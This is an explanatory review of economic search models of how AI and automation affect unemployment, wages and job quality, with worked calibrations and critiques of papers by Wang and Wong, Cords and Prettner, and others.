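The table compares the effects of improving only the machines across the versions. In the delayed version, a machine starts producing one quarter after the firm installs it.

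| Version | Unemployment | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 benchmark | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 2020, low search frictions | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| 2023, delayed production | Falls | Rises by 0.2–0.4% | Falls |
| 2023, firms can automate filled jobs | Rises | Rises by 2–4% | Falls |
| 2023, machines need skilled workers | Rises slightly | Rises by up to 0.3% for the less skilled | Rises slightly |

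The wage falls only in the 2020 benchmark, where workers and machines make identical goods. In the 2023 versions, better machines make automated goods more plentiful and raise the relative price of what workers produce. This raises y in the wage bargain and can outweigh the effect of a higher V. The prediction that better machines reduce pay therefore depends on the firm's threat point and on how closely machine output substitutes for workers' output.

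## When AI learns from workers and can replace them

Wang and Wong reverse the order of events in Leduc and Liu's main model. In their model, a firm cannot automate a job until it has hired someone to do it, because AI learns the work from the people who use it. A new hire therefore gives the firm her output now and a chance to replace her later, and she and the firm bargain over both.

### How AI learns and when it replaces people

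Let N be employment as a share of the labour force and A the capability of AI. (Matching efficiency, the earlier meaning of A, stays at 1 here.) Capability grows as AI learns from workers, at rate μ, and decays through errors and malfunctions, at rate δ:

dA/dt = (μN − δ)A.

AI adds what it learns from any worker to a common stock of knowledge. Growth therefore depends on total employment, and no firm has exclusive use of what its own workers teach AI.

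More capable AI makes workers more productive, and it also makes them easier to replace. In each filled job, the firm gets an option to produce without the worker at rate

τ = ρμA,

where ρ measures how exposed the job is. Using the option is worth R to the firm. If the firm passes it up, that option is gone, although others will arrive later at the same rate.

When an option arrives, the firm first tries to renegotiate the wage. It will keep the worker only if the job is worth at least R to it, and she will stay only if the job is worth at least as much to her as unemployment. They divide a joint surplus of S, so both conditions can hold only if S is at least R. If R is larger, the talks fail and AI replaces her.

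### The wage of a new hire and the renegotiated wage

Output grows as AI improves, so it is convenient to measure every value in units of a worker's current output, which keeps y at 1. Suppose that R exceeds S, so that every option ends a job. In a steady state, the value equations are

rE = w − (λ + τ)(E − U)

rJ = y − w − λJ + τ(R − J).

The worker can now lose her job in two ways, and at rate τ the firm exchanges a filled job for a machine. Adding the two sides' gains gives (r + λ + τ)S = y − rU + τR. The firm has no machine when it hires, so its threat point is zero and the worker's gain is βS. Her wage is then rU + β(r + λ + τ)S, or

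w(new) = β(y + τR) + (1 − β)rU.

This is the basic wage formula with y + τR in place of y. The worker receives a share of the replacement gain in advance, as in the version of Leduc and Liu's model where firms can automate filled jobs.

Now suppose that R is smaller than S. An option raises the firm's threat point from zero to R, which leaves only S − R to divide. The worker's gain falls by βR, from βS to β(S − R), and the firm's rises by the same amount, from (1 − β)S to (1 − β)S + βR. The surplus is still S, because renegotiation changes only a payment between them. Her output, the chance that the job ends and her alternatives elsewhere stay the same. A second renegotiation starts from the same S and R, so it leads to the same wage as the first.

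To shift βR to the firm over the remaining life of the job, the wage has to be lower by β(r + λ)R a year:

w(renegotiated) = βy + (1 − β)rU − β(r + λ)R.

If output grows at rate g, r + λ − g replaces r + λ. The yearly reduction then grows with output, so it can start smaller.

The formula for a new hire's wage is the same whether the firm will later renegotiate or replace her. If it will renegotiate, she can expect to lose βR at rate τ, and the extra βτR in her starting wage exactly makes up for that.

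For example, with the baseline job-finding rate, a machine worth only R = 0.1, and τ = 0.44 (the rate at the start of Wang and Wong's simulation), the surplus is 0.306, the same as without AI. A new hire earns 0.983, compared with 0.961 without AI, and her wage falls to 0.948 when the first option arrives. At that moment, her gain from the job drops from 0.153 to 0.103, and the firm's rises from 0.153 to 0.203.

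In the May 2025 version of the paper, Wang and Wong also track the share of workers on the lower wage. In a steady state without replacement, this share is τ/(τ + λ), or 68% in the example. The average wage is then 0.959, barely lower than without AI. The small difference comes from discounting, since the firm pays the higher wage first and recovers the money later. When the firm and the worker both foresee the threat of replacement at hiring, it mostly changes the timing of pay. Workers hired before anyone expected AI would take the pay cut without having received the higher initial wage, so studies of existing employees could find larger losses than new hires would have.

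### Three long-run outcomes

| Outcome | Do firms replace workers? | AI capability | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | Fades to zero | f/(f + λ) |
| Some AI | Yes | Settles at a fixed level | δ/μ |
| Unbounded AI | No | Grows without limit at rate μN − δ | f/(f + λ) |

If workers cannot teach AI fast enough to make up for its errors, its capability falls toward zero and the economy returns to the basic search model. At the baseline, learning adds 0.632 × 0.95 = 0.60 to the annual growth rate of capability and errors subtract 0.462, so capability grows.

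In the middle outcome, capability stops growing at a positive level. The equation for A allows this only if μN = δ, so

N = δ/μ = 0.462/0.632 = 73%.

When more than 73% of people work, AI learns faster than its capability decays, so firms get more frequent opportunities to replace workers and replace more of them. When fewer than 73% work, capability shrinks and replacement slows. Wang and Wong compare this to predators and prey, with AI as the predator. Under some parameter values, employment and AI capability cycle before they settle, but at the published values employment approaches 73% without cycling.

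The job-finding rate does not appear in this result, which is unusual for a search model. It affects how capable AI becomes instead. In a steady state, the number of people finding work, f(1 − N), must equal the number losing it, (λ + τ)N. With N = δ/μ, this gives

τ = f(μ/δ − 1) − λ.

Anything that helps people find jobs gives AI more workers to learn from, so its capability rises until additional replacements cancel the gain in employment. A lower exposure ρ doesn't raise long-run employment either. If ρ were half as large, capability would settle at twice the level and firms would replace people just as often. AI that learns faster or makes fewer errors lowers employment.

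Unbounded AI requires S to stay at or above R, so that firms always prefer to keep their workers. Expectations of fast growth can be self-fulfilling. They raise the value of a worker's future output, so firms keep her, and high employment then helps AI to learn, which produces the growth. Options eventually arrive almost as soon as a job begins. The starting-wage premium then becomes something like a one-off hiring payment worth βR, and the worker earns the renegotiated wage from then on.

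At the published values, this outcome would need a surplus of at least 1.949, but the surplus would be only 0.327, so Wang and Wong rule it out for their main calibration. It would become possible if machines cost much more to use or workers had a much lower bargaining weight. The middle outcome may then be possible too, and no one could tell from present data which of the two the economy will reach.

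### Calibration and results

The labour market parameters are the same as in the baseline table, with a vacancy cost of κ = 0.077. The next table gives the parameters for AI.

| Parameter | Value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, μ | 0.632 | Machine-learning references from 2016 and 2021; a 2025 survey of AI use at work |
| Error rate, δ | 0.462 | Moore's law, read as a half-life of 18 months |
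| Exposure, ρ | 0.618 | A 2018 score of how suitable occupations are for machine learning |
| Elasticity of output with respect to A | 1.069 | A 2023 study of AI use and firms' sales |
| Initial capability | 1.130 | A 14% productivity gain among customer-support agents, published in 2025 |
| Cost of AI, as a share of its output | 0.0043 | Business spending on AI in 2023–2024 |

Wang and Wong assume that a machine produces as much as the worker it replaces until it fails. Its value is therefore

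R = (1 − cost share)/(r + δ) = 0.9957/0.511 = 1.949,

or almost two years of a worker's output. The firm pays no wage for this output, whereas the surplus from employing a person in the basic model is worth less than four months of output. R exceeds S along the whole simulated path, so renegotiation always fails and nobody ever earns the renegotiated wage.

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
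|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 95% | 83.5% | – | 73.2% |
| Gain in AI capability | – | 45.5% | 94% | 321% |
| Gain in output per worker | – | 49.3% | 103% | 366% |
| Job-finding rate per year | 3.94 | – | – | 5.64 |

Employment falls by 23%, or about 22 percentage points, and about half of the fall happens within five years. Output per worker rises to 4.7 times its starting level. Firms post more vacancies because each hire now gives them a chance to obtain a machine, so people find work faster. But jobs last less than six months on average, compared with almost five years before AI.

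Employment falls much faster at the start of the simulation than the five-year figure suggests. Options initially arrive at a rate of 0.44 a year, which raises the total rate of job loss from 0.207 to 0.648. With a job-finding rate of 3.94, employment falls towards 3.94/4.59, or 86%, and gets most of the way there within a few months. Unemployment would therefore be about 14% by the end of the first year. The calibration starts from the US job-finding rate of 2023, and US unemployment stayed below 5% from then until the end of 2025.

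Wang and Wong compare their model's five-year employment loss of 11.5 percentage points with layoffs of 5% to 15% at companies such as Meta, Dell and Intel. The comparison offers little support for the model's figure, which is the net fall in employment across the whole economy. Individual companies made the layoffs, often for several reasons, and the people they dismissed could find work elsewhere.

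The early loss is large mainly because of the exposure parameter. Wang and Wong set it to 0.618 by rescaling occupations' average score for suitability for machine learning, which is 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The score measures how well machine learning suits the work, but the model uses it as a measure of how often employers get a workable chance to replace someone. If exposure were one tenth as large, employment would at first move toward about 94%, but its long-run level would still be 73%.

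### A wage of 3.7 times output

Wang and Wong do not state the wage that their long-run results imply, but it follows from the published values. Options arrive at rate τ = 0.618 × 0.632 × 4.766 = 1.86 a year, the job-finding rate is 5.643, and the surplus is 0.8735. The reservation wage is then

rU = 0.319 + 0.5 × 5.643 × 0.8735 = 2.78,

and a new hire earns

w = 0.5 × (1 + 1.86 × 1.949) + 0.5 × 2.78 = 3.7.

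By this calculation, the worker's wage is 3.7 times what she produces, and even at the start of the simulation it is 1.7 times.

The firm accepts the loss because it expects to get the machine. It loses about 2.7 times the worker's output per year, but usually for only a few months. Nine in ten jobs end with the firm holding an option worth 1.949. The rest end for other reasons, and the firm never recovers its money. The average gain just covers the average loss plus the cost of recruiting. The reservation wage is also above output, because the worker could soon find another firm willing to make the same payment.

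Free entry also means that firms do not keep the profit from replacing people. In this model, most of the value of the new machines goes to the workers they will replace, as wages. Per member of the labour force and per year, workers produce 0.73 and the machines are worth 2.66, both in units of one worker's output. Firms pay 2.71 of this total in wages and spend 0.66 on vacancies, which leaves them almost nothing beyond a normal return.

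Such a wage is hard to believe as actual pay, and it contradicts part of the calibration. Wang and Wong set unemployment benefits at 0.24 by taking 40% of a wage equal to 60% of output. At the model's own starting wage of 1.7, those benefits would replace only 14% of pay.

The two sides could reach an equivalent deal through severance pay. If the worker earned what she produced and received about 1.45 years of output whenever AI replaced her, she and the firm would be as well off as with the wage of 3.7, since neither is risk averse in the model. The firm would no longer have to finance a loss for months before it got the AI. But it would have to promise a very large payment when hiring her and keep that promise when the option to replace her arrived.

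If firms could neither pay in advance nor commit to severance, the results would depend on what set the wage instead. If a firm could pay at most what the job produces, so that w = 1, a hire would be worth 1.71 to the firm at the published long-run rates, instead of 0.44. With the same vacancy cost, firms would post vacancies until people found work in about two weeks on average and lost it about six weeks later. A vacancy cost 3.9 times as high would keep the job-finding rate at its published long-run level. The worker's gain from a job would then be only 0.09, or 5% of the surplus, although the formal bargaining weight is one half.

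Employment would be 73% in both cases, because the cap changes neither the learning rate nor the error rate. The prediction that workers share in the gains therefore depends on the implausible wage, but the prediction about jobs does not. If Wang and Wong's model is right about job losses but wages are ordinary, we should expect displaced workers to have received very little of the value of the machines.

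### How firm the 73% is

Long-run employment depends on only two parameters, and the evidence for both is weak. To set the learning parameter, Wang and Wong start from a "learning rate" of 0.001, a common value in machine learning, and treat it as a 0.1% gain in capability per hour. They multiply this by 2,000 working hours a year and by the 30% of workers who use AI. But in machine learning, the learning rate is the size of the step by which a training algorithm adjusts a system's parameters, and it does not by itself measure how much more capable the system becomes in an hour.

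Wang and Wong base the error rate on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. They turn this into a decay rate by assuming that AI loses half its capability every 18 months unless it learns from workers. As a cross-check, they note that an error rate of 4% a month gives a similar value. They cite error rates of 2% to 15% from research on language processing, but test error rates don't measure how fast a system gets worse.

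The table below applies the formula δ/μ to the ranges Wang and Wong cite, changing one input at a time. It treats the language-processing errors as monthly rates, as Wang and Wong do.

| Input | Low value | Long-run employment | High value | Long-run employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of AI capability | 17 months | 77% | 19 months | 69% |
| Monthly error rate | 2% | 38% | 15% | AI fades |
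| Share of workers using AI | 20% | AI fades | 40% | 55% |
| Machine-learning rate | 0.0001 | AI fades | 0.01 | 7% |

Wang and Wong report that changing the half-life by one month moves the employment loss from 23% to 18.5% or 27.1%. The wider ranges include almost every possible result, from no lasting effect to the loss of most jobs. The model is therefore more useful for showing how learning and replacement interact than for predicting how many people will lose work.

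Some of the paper's robustness checks are less reassuring than they look. The employment loss stays at 23% when the bargaining weight changes, unemployment benefits rise or AI becomes more expensive. But as long as firms still replace workers, the loss in the formula depends only on δ and μ, which none of these changes affects.

Wang and Wong also consider firms that always have a less profitable machine ready. If it is worth half as much as the usual one, they report that the share of workers displaced by AI rises from 17% to 21%, and conclude that the long-run employment loss would be larger. But as they describe it, this extension leaves the equation for capability unchanged, so employment should still be δ/μ. More of the unemployed would have lost their jobs to AI and fewer for other reasons. The 17% is also puzzling, because their formula for the displaced share gives 24% at the published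 long-run values.

### The match to a forecast

As evidence for the calibration, Wang and Wong report that productivity in the model rises by 7.08% over the first ten years, close to a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 7% to global output over a decade. But they also report that output per worker rises by 103% over the same period. The two figures agree only if 7.08% is growth per year, since the natural logarithm of 2.03, divided by ten, is 0.0708.

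The Goldman Sachs forecast amounts to about 0.7% a year over ten years, so the model's growth of 7% a year is roughly ten times as fast. The same forecast has US labour productivity growth rising by 1.5 percentage points a year, which is also far below 7. The forecast therefore doesn't match the model and is evidence against its calibration.

The mistake also seems to affect the 0.16-point fall in unemployment that Wang and Wong attribute to computers, which in their simulation raise productivity but replace nobody. The job-finding rates they publish for this exercise imply productivity growth of about 7% a year, several times what the United States achieved during the computer age. With growth of 2% a year, the fall would be about 0.04 points, as in the basic model. Their conclusion that AI differs from computers mainly because it replaces people does not depend on this number.

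The comparison with the forecast appears in Wang and Wong's February 2026 working paper. The version they published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* that year may differ.

The other two comparisons with outside evidence also help only a little. The model reproduces an estimate of how vacancies respond to AI almost exactly, at 0.16. It also implies that the stocks of firms exposed to AI return an extra 0.1% a day, but outside estimates range from −0.25% to 0.4%, so a model in which AI had no effect would also fit.

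### What it costs to replace someone

The cost of 0.43% comes from dividing $8.025 billion of yearly business spending on generative AI by total US business sales of $1,851 billion. The sales figure is almost certainly for one month, since US output alone was more than $27 trillion in 2023. With a full year of sales, the share would be about 0.04%. This correction would raise R only from 1.949 to 1.957. The May 2025 version gives the ratio as 0.12% but uses 0.43% in the model.

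The larger problem is that this ratio divides spending on AI by the sales of all firms, including those that use no AI, so it does not measure the cost of replacing a worker. If AI produced 1% of everything firms sold, the corrected figure would mean that it cost 3.6% of its own output. If it produced 0.1%, the cost would be 36%. A firm that replaces an employee may also have to pay to integrate the AI, supervise it and correct its mistakes, and little of that would be counted as spending on AI.

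Wang and Wong try a cost of 10% of output and find the same employment loss. Much higher costs also lead to the middle outcome. At a cost of 50% of output, the machine would be worth 0.98 and firms would still replace workers whenever they could. With the vacancy cost unchanged, a new hire would earn about 1.7 times output in the long run. If the model's job-finding rate is fixed, firms always replace workers when the cost is below 83% of output and never do so in the long run when it is above 84%. Either outcome is possible between those values.

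Firms in the model readily replace people because a machine does the whole job as well as a person until it fails. If the machine produced only half as much, R would fall about as much as it would with a cost of 50%. If it produced less than about a sixth as much, firms would keep their workers. The result therefore depends more on the assumption that AI can do the entire job than on the measured price of AI.

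### Older inputs and newer measurements

Most of the evidence for the AI parameters predates 2025. The exposure score dates from 2018, before today's language models, and the spending figures cover the first two years after ChatGPT appeared. The survey of AI use is from 2025, and the study of customer-support agents was published that year but first circulated in 2023. Updating the figures for AI use at work would change the results most, because long-run employment falls proportionally as more workers use AI. If fewer than about 23% of workers used AI, it would never take off in the model.

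Moder and Pommer, in *AI and the US labour market*, find that from 2019 to 2025 AI widened the gap in employment growth between occupations at high and low risk of substitution, but that no corresponding gap opened in wages. The employment result agrees with the direction of Wang and Wong's prediction, but the wage result does not. In their model, if two occupations differed only in exposure, workers in the exposed one would earn a premium of βτR for the risk of replacement, or about 43% of output at the start of the simulation.

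Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, link US wage records to a survey of firms from 2022 and 2023. They find that workers exposed to AI gained on average compared with other workers, especially in occupations where firms did their own research and development on AI. One possible explanation is that these firms needed data that only their own workers could provide. Wang and Wong's model cannot capture this because everything AI learns goes into the common stock. A firm in their model pays a premium for the chance to replace the worker, but it doesn't pay for what she teaches the AI.

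Newer forecasts could also replace the one from 2023. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes a survey from between October 2025 and February 2026 in which economists forecast output and employment separately under three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. They gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% probability. Such forecasts suit this kind of model better than a single growth figure, because a calibration that produces fast growth should be compared with what economists expect if AI improves quickly.

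## When automation changes what workers can get elsewhere

Automation can lower a worker's pay even if no machine can do her job. Suppose a care assistant could also work in a warehouse. If warehouses automate and hire fewer people, she would take longer to find another job, so her reservation wage falls. She and her employer then agree on a lower wage, although her output has not changed and the replacement value R in her own job is still zero.

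### How slower job finding lowers the wage

As in the earlier participation example, halving the job-finding rate f from 3.942 to 1.971 a year lowers the wage from 0.961 to 0.930 at β = 0.5. The next table repeats the calculation for other bargaining weights, keeping output at 1, and adds a case in which people find jobs twice as fast.

| β | Wage at baseline | Wage if f halves | Wage if f doubles |
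|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.850 |
| 0.17 | 0.844 | 0.755 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.930 | 0.979 |
| 0.8 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.995 |

When f halves, a worker with β = 0.1 loses 14% of her pay, while a worker with β = 0.5 loses 3%. Part of the reason is that the reservation wage has a weight of 1 − β in the wage, as in the one-period bargain. The reservation wage itself also falls further for the worker with the lower weight, by 0.117 instead of 0.062. Written out in full, it is

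rU = z + (y − z)·βf/(r + λ + βf).

At β = 0.5, βf is almost eight times as large as r + λ, so the fraction is 0.89 and falls only to 0.79 when f halves. At β = 0.1, the same halving lowers the fraction from 0.61 to 0.44. A worker with a high bargaining weight has a reservation wage close to her output, and she keeps most of that reservation wage even if her search takes twice as long.

The pattern reverses when β is very small. A worker with no bargaining weight earns z no matter how easily she could find another job, so she loses nothing when job finding slows. At the baseline rates, the loss is largest when β is about 0.08.

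### What could keep job finding low

Lower pay gives firms a reason to hire. In the example with β = 0.5, the firm's gain from filling a job rises from 0.153 to 0.274 when f halves. With free entry, firms would post more vacancies until f returned to its old level. This would happen even if displaced workers joined the search, because vacancies grow in proportion to the number of job seekers.

A lasting fall in f therefore needs a cause that free entry cannot undo. To halve f in the baseline example, matching efficiency would have to fall from 1 to 0.53, or the vacancy cost would have to rise to 3.6 times its original level. AI applicants could also lower f by taking openings. Automation might also make employers and job seekers choosier. Faia, Laffitte and colleagues (2020), in *Automation, Globalization and Vanishing Jobs*, argue that this can lengthen unemployment, and find support in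 data on 92 occupations in 13 European countries from 1995 to 2010.

Job finding also falls if the remaining jobs become less valuable to employers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, displaced workers spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue. If workers spend half of their income on a sector's products and recover 30% of their lost pay, each displaced worker reduces the sector's revenue by 35% of her former wage. The paper's baseline model has no search or wage bargaining, but in a search model the lost revenue would lower y, even in jobs that no machine can do.

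### Robots and two kinds of workers

Prices can also carry the effect from one job to another. Cords and Prettner (2018), in *Technological Unemployment Revisited*, model separate labour markets for low-skilled and high-skilled workers. Each worker produces one unit of an intermediate good, so the price of that good is the value of her output, y. Robots make the same good as low-skilled workers. Firms combine the two goods, together with ordinary capital, into final output. The combination is

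[γ(L + P)^σ + (1 − γ)H^σ]^(1/σ),

where L and H are low-skilled and high-skilled employment, P is the number of robots, γ is the weight on the low-skilled good, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one good replaces the other.

More robots increase the supply of the low-skilled good, which makes the high-skilled good relatively scarce. For example, suppose γ and σ are both 0.5, the two groups have equal employment, and there are no robots at first. Adding robots equal to 56% of low-skilled employment lowers the price of the low-skilled good by 10% and raises the price of the high-skilled good by 12.5%. The table shows results from the baseline search model at these prices, with free entry and a vacancy cost of 0.039.

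| | Before robots, both groups | Low-skilled, with robots | High-skilled, with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 1 | 0.900 | 1.125 |
| Job-finding rate per year | 3.94 | 3.62 | 4.31 |
| Wage | 0.961 | 0.864 | 1.082 |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

Cords and Prettner prove that tightness, wages and unemployment always move in these directions in their model. Robots reduce the profit from a low-skilled job, so firms post fewer low-skilled vacancies. Robots also raise the profit from a high-skilled job. High-skilled workers gain both because their output is worth more and because they could find another job faster.

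For small changes, the effect on the wage has a price part and a job-finding part:

Δw = [β(r + λ + f)/(r + λ + βf)]·Δy + [β(1 − β)(r + λ)(y − z)/(r + λ + βf)²]·Δf.

Cords and Prettner's printed formula omits a factor of β from the second part, which makes that part twice as large as it should be at β = 0.5 but doesn't change its sign. At the baseline, the coefficient on Δy is 0.94 and that on Δf is only 0.009. Of the 0.097 that low-skilled workers lose in the table, 0.050 comes from the lower value of their own output, 0.044 from lower pay in the other jobs they could take, and 0.003 from slower job finding.

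The care assistant in the opening example loses through the last two. If her own output is still worth 1 but all her alternatives are in the low-skilled market, her wage falls from 0.961 to 0.914. She loses almost half as much as workers who compete with robots directly, and nearly all of her loss comes from lower pay in other jobs rather than longer job searches.

Cords and Prettner treat the number of robots as given. If investors could choose that number freely, they would add robots until the price of the low-skilled good fell to the yearly cost of a robot that does one worker's job. Low-skilled pay would then fall as robots became cheaper.

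The net effect of robots on employment depends on the country. Using German data, Cords and Prettner (2019) calculate that one more robot eliminates 1.66 low-skilled manufacturing jobs and creates 3.42 high-skilled ones, a net gain of 1.76. In the published version, Cords and Prettner (2022) find that the high-skilled jobs robots create outnumber the low-skilled jobs they destroy in Austria and Germany but are fewer in Australia and the United States. If workers can acquire skills, robots raise employment in all four countries.

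The split between countries roughly agrees with the evidence summarised in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022), in which robots reduced total employment in the United States but not in Germany or Japan. The German calculation fits less well by sector. *German Robots* finds that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, and that new jobs in services made up for the loss. It also finds that manufacturing shrank because young people entering the labour market found fewer new jobs there, while existing workers were more likely to stay with their employer, at lower pay. A bargaining model would predict lower pay if jobs elsewhere became harder to get, but a fall in the value of these workers' own work could also explain it.

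### Automation that speeds up both hiring and job loss

Automation can also make jobs easier to find. In *Looking Ahead at the Effects of Automation in an Economy with Matching Frictions* (Guimarães and Gil, 2020), each new firm creates a task that either a worker or a machine can perform. Workers have a larger advantage in some tasks than in others. Each month, with probability ψ, a worker's productivity in her task takes a new random value. If the new value is below a threshold, the firm dismisses her and installs a machine.

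When they bargain, the firm has two alternatives to the worker. It can look for someone else, or it can install a machine worth R at a cost of k. With D as the monthly discount factor, the wage maximises

(E − U)^β · [J − max(DJ − κ/q, DR − k)]^(1−β).

If the worker is much better than a machine at the task, the firm's best alternative is another worker. If the firm refuses to agree, it must then wait a month and pay the hiring cost, κ/q. In a tighter labour market, this cost is higher and the worker could find another job sooner, both of which raise her wage. Better machines weaken the bargaining position only of workers who have a small advantage over them.

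More productive machines lead firms to dismiss more workers. They also lead more firms to enter, because a firm pays to create its task before it knows whether a worker or a machine will suit it better. Even firms that have to start with a worker gain from the chance to automate later. Guimarães and Gil point to Uber, which relied on human drivers but treated future driverless cars as part of the company's value in its prospectus.

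Let N be the share of people in work. A small change in job finding or job loss changes employment by

%ΔN = (1 − N)·(%Δf − %Δ separations).

Employment therefore rises only if the job-finding rate increases by a larger percentage than the rate at which jobs end. The table lists the percentage changes when machines become 1% more productive, in the version where all new firms can choose between a worker and a machine. N starts at 78%.

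| ψ per month | Job finding | Separations | Employment | Employment if wages ignore outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.76 | 0 | +0.17 | +1.53 |
| 0.01 | +0.76 | +0.19 | +0.12 | +1.50 |
| 0.05 | +0.82 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.35 |
| 0.15 | +1.25 | +13.08 | −2.51 | +0.69 |

Employment rises if ψ is below about 0.02, that is, if a worker's advantage in a task lasts at least four years on average. If advantages change faster, firms have more occasions to dismiss workers, and job loss grows much more than hiring. Guimarães and Gil infer from past employment growth that ψ has been about 0.02 or lower, and suggest that AI could raise it by adapting quickly to new tasks. They do not estimate ψ directly, so the model shows why ψ should be measured but does not predict whether employment will rise or fall.

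The last column replaces the Nash wage with a fixed weighted average of the worker's income out of work and her productivity. This wage does not rise when jobs become easier to find, so firms create many more jobs, and employment falls only if ψ is about 0.2 or more. When ψ is 0.15, the improvement in workers' alternatives under bargaining turns a 0.69% gain in employment into a 2.51% loss. This is the reverse of the care assistant's situation, because automation raises her pay by tightening the labour market, and the higher pay limits hiring.

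The size of the loss depends on other assumptions too. If most tasks are close to the point where a machine would be as good as a worker, the same improvement in machines can reduce employment by 6.65%. If customers see work by people and by machines as different products, the loss at ψ = 0.15 shrinks from 2.51% to 0.25%. Extra machine output then lowers its own price, so firms have less reason to replace people.

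### When outside options determine the quality of jobs

In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), the worker keeps her task, but AI changes how much effort the firm wants from her. The firm cannot observe effort, only whether the result is good. High effort always produces y, and low effort produces y with probability p and nothing otherwise. High effort costs the worker c_H, and low effort costs her c_L.

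To get high effort, the firm pays w for a good result and nothing for a bad one. The worker makes the effort if w − c_H is at least pw − c_L, and she takes the job only if w − c_H is at least rU. The lowest wage that meets both conditions is

w(good job) = max[(c_H − c_L)/(1 − p), rU + c_H].

A firm that accepts low effort pays rU + c_L. Fahn and colleagues call this a bad job. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, so c_L falls by more than c_H. Workers are then more tempted to do merely passable work, and a firm that wants excellent work has to pay more to get it.

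The firm sets pay through a take-it-or-leave-it offer rather than Nash bargaining. In a bad job, the worker gets what she could get elsewhere, as she would with β = 0. In a good job, she may get more, but only because the firm needs to motivate her. As long as the first term in the formula is larger, a small fall in rU doesn't change her pay. A larger fall can lead the firm to replace the good job with a bad one, and her pay then drops suddenly. Under Nash bargaining, any fall in rU lowers the wage by 1 − β times the size of the fall.

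The labour market can amplify the shift to bad jobs. AI reduces the profit from good jobs, so firms post fewer vacancies and people take longer to find work. This lowers rU, which makes a bad job cheaper to offer. The next example uses the baseline values of y, z, r and λ, with p = 0.6, c_H = 0.47 and a vacancy cost set so that f is 3.94 before AI. AI reduces c_L from 0.15 to 0.09 and leaves c_H unchanged.

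| | Good jobs before AI | Good jobs with AI, f unchanged | Good jobs with AI, f adjusts | Bad jobs with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Job-finding rate | 3.94 | 3.94 | 0.99 | 3.77 |
| Reservation wage, rU | 0.329 | 0.470 | 0.447 | 0.319 |
| Firm's profit per year | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Profit if one firm offers a bad job instead | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

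If the job-finding rate did not change, good jobs would survive, because a firm that switched to a bad job would earn 0.04 instead of 0.05. Once vacancies adjust, a firm that switches earns 0.06, so every firm switches. Firms and workers both end up slightly worse off than before AI, and unemployment rises from 5.0% to 5.2%. Pay falls by half, but workers also put in much less effort, so their pay minus the cost of effort falls only from 0.330 to 0.319.

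The collapse depends on high effort being barely worthwhile. In the example with AI, high effort adds 0.40 to expected output and 0.38 to the worker's disutility. Fahn and colleagues' proof that employment can fall requires a similarly small advantage. With a larger one, the high pay at other firms keeps rU high enough for good jobs to continue. Fahn and colleagues also assume that firms offer good jobs whenever the market can sustain them, although for some values of z either kind of job could prevail. They expect that good jobs would be more likely to survive if workers had more bargaining power.

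### When technology improves the worker's alternatives

Technology that makes leisure more enjoyable raises z. In the basic model, this raises the wage slightly and reduces hiring. In the model of Fahn and colleagues, where z also includes leisure and home production, a higher z can keep firms from switching to bad jobs. If z were 0.40 in the example with AI, good jobs would survive and the reservation wage would be 0.463, compared with 0.40 under bad jobs. Unemployment would also be higher, at 17% rather than 9%, because the high pay needed to motivate workers leaves firms little profit. Job seekers would still be better off with good jobs, despite the longer wait.

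Automation can also improve life out of work by raising benefits. Cords and Prettner describe an earlier model by Prettner and Strulik (2017) in which taxes on wages finance the benefits. As automation raises high-skilled wages, benefits rise too, while low-skilled wages stagnate, so some low-skilled workers eventually prefer not to work. Their unemployment is voluntary, unlike unemployment caused by a shortage of vacancies.

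Faster job search affects pay more than better leisure does, especially for workers with a low bargaining weight. If technology doubled the efficiency of matching in the baseline model, f would rise to 8.13 and the wage to 0.980, and unemployment would fall to 2.5%. Firms would fill vacancies about twice as fast, but the higher wage would halve their profit from each job, so with free entry they would be no better off. The technology would have these effects only if it produced more matches, and a tool that only let everyone send more applications for the same jobs would leave f unchanged.

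How self-employment affects the bargain depends on whether it leaves time to look for a job. If a person can earn an extra 0.05 a year from occasional work while she searches, z rises by 0.05 and her wage by only 0.003 at a given job-finding rate. If working for herself means giving up the search, it has to pay more than her reservation wage of 0.922 to affect the bargain. An employee who could earn 0.95 a year on her own, counting any difference in how pleasant the work is, could negotiate a wage of 0.975. An unemployed person with the same opportunity would stop looking for a job.

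Better outside options can also end existing jobs. Guimarães and Gil describe a 1998 model by Mortensen and Pissarides in which new technology requires new equipment. Faster progress raises wages throughout the market, so firms with old equipment must pay more without producing more, and they close jobs sooner. If firms can update their equipment cheaply without dismissing anyone, faster progress can raise employment instead. Whether workers gain from better outside options therefore depends partly on whether their current employer can use the technology that improved those options.

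### What fixed wages leave out

*Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates a labour market with fixed wages, so worse job prospects cannot lower anyone's pay. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, each with eight positions at the start. People find openings through a matching function, while AI systems see every opening immediately and apply to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant and can replace a person with an AI system if the savings would cover the cost of firing.

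| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Fewer people employed | Dismissals per run | Positions at firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

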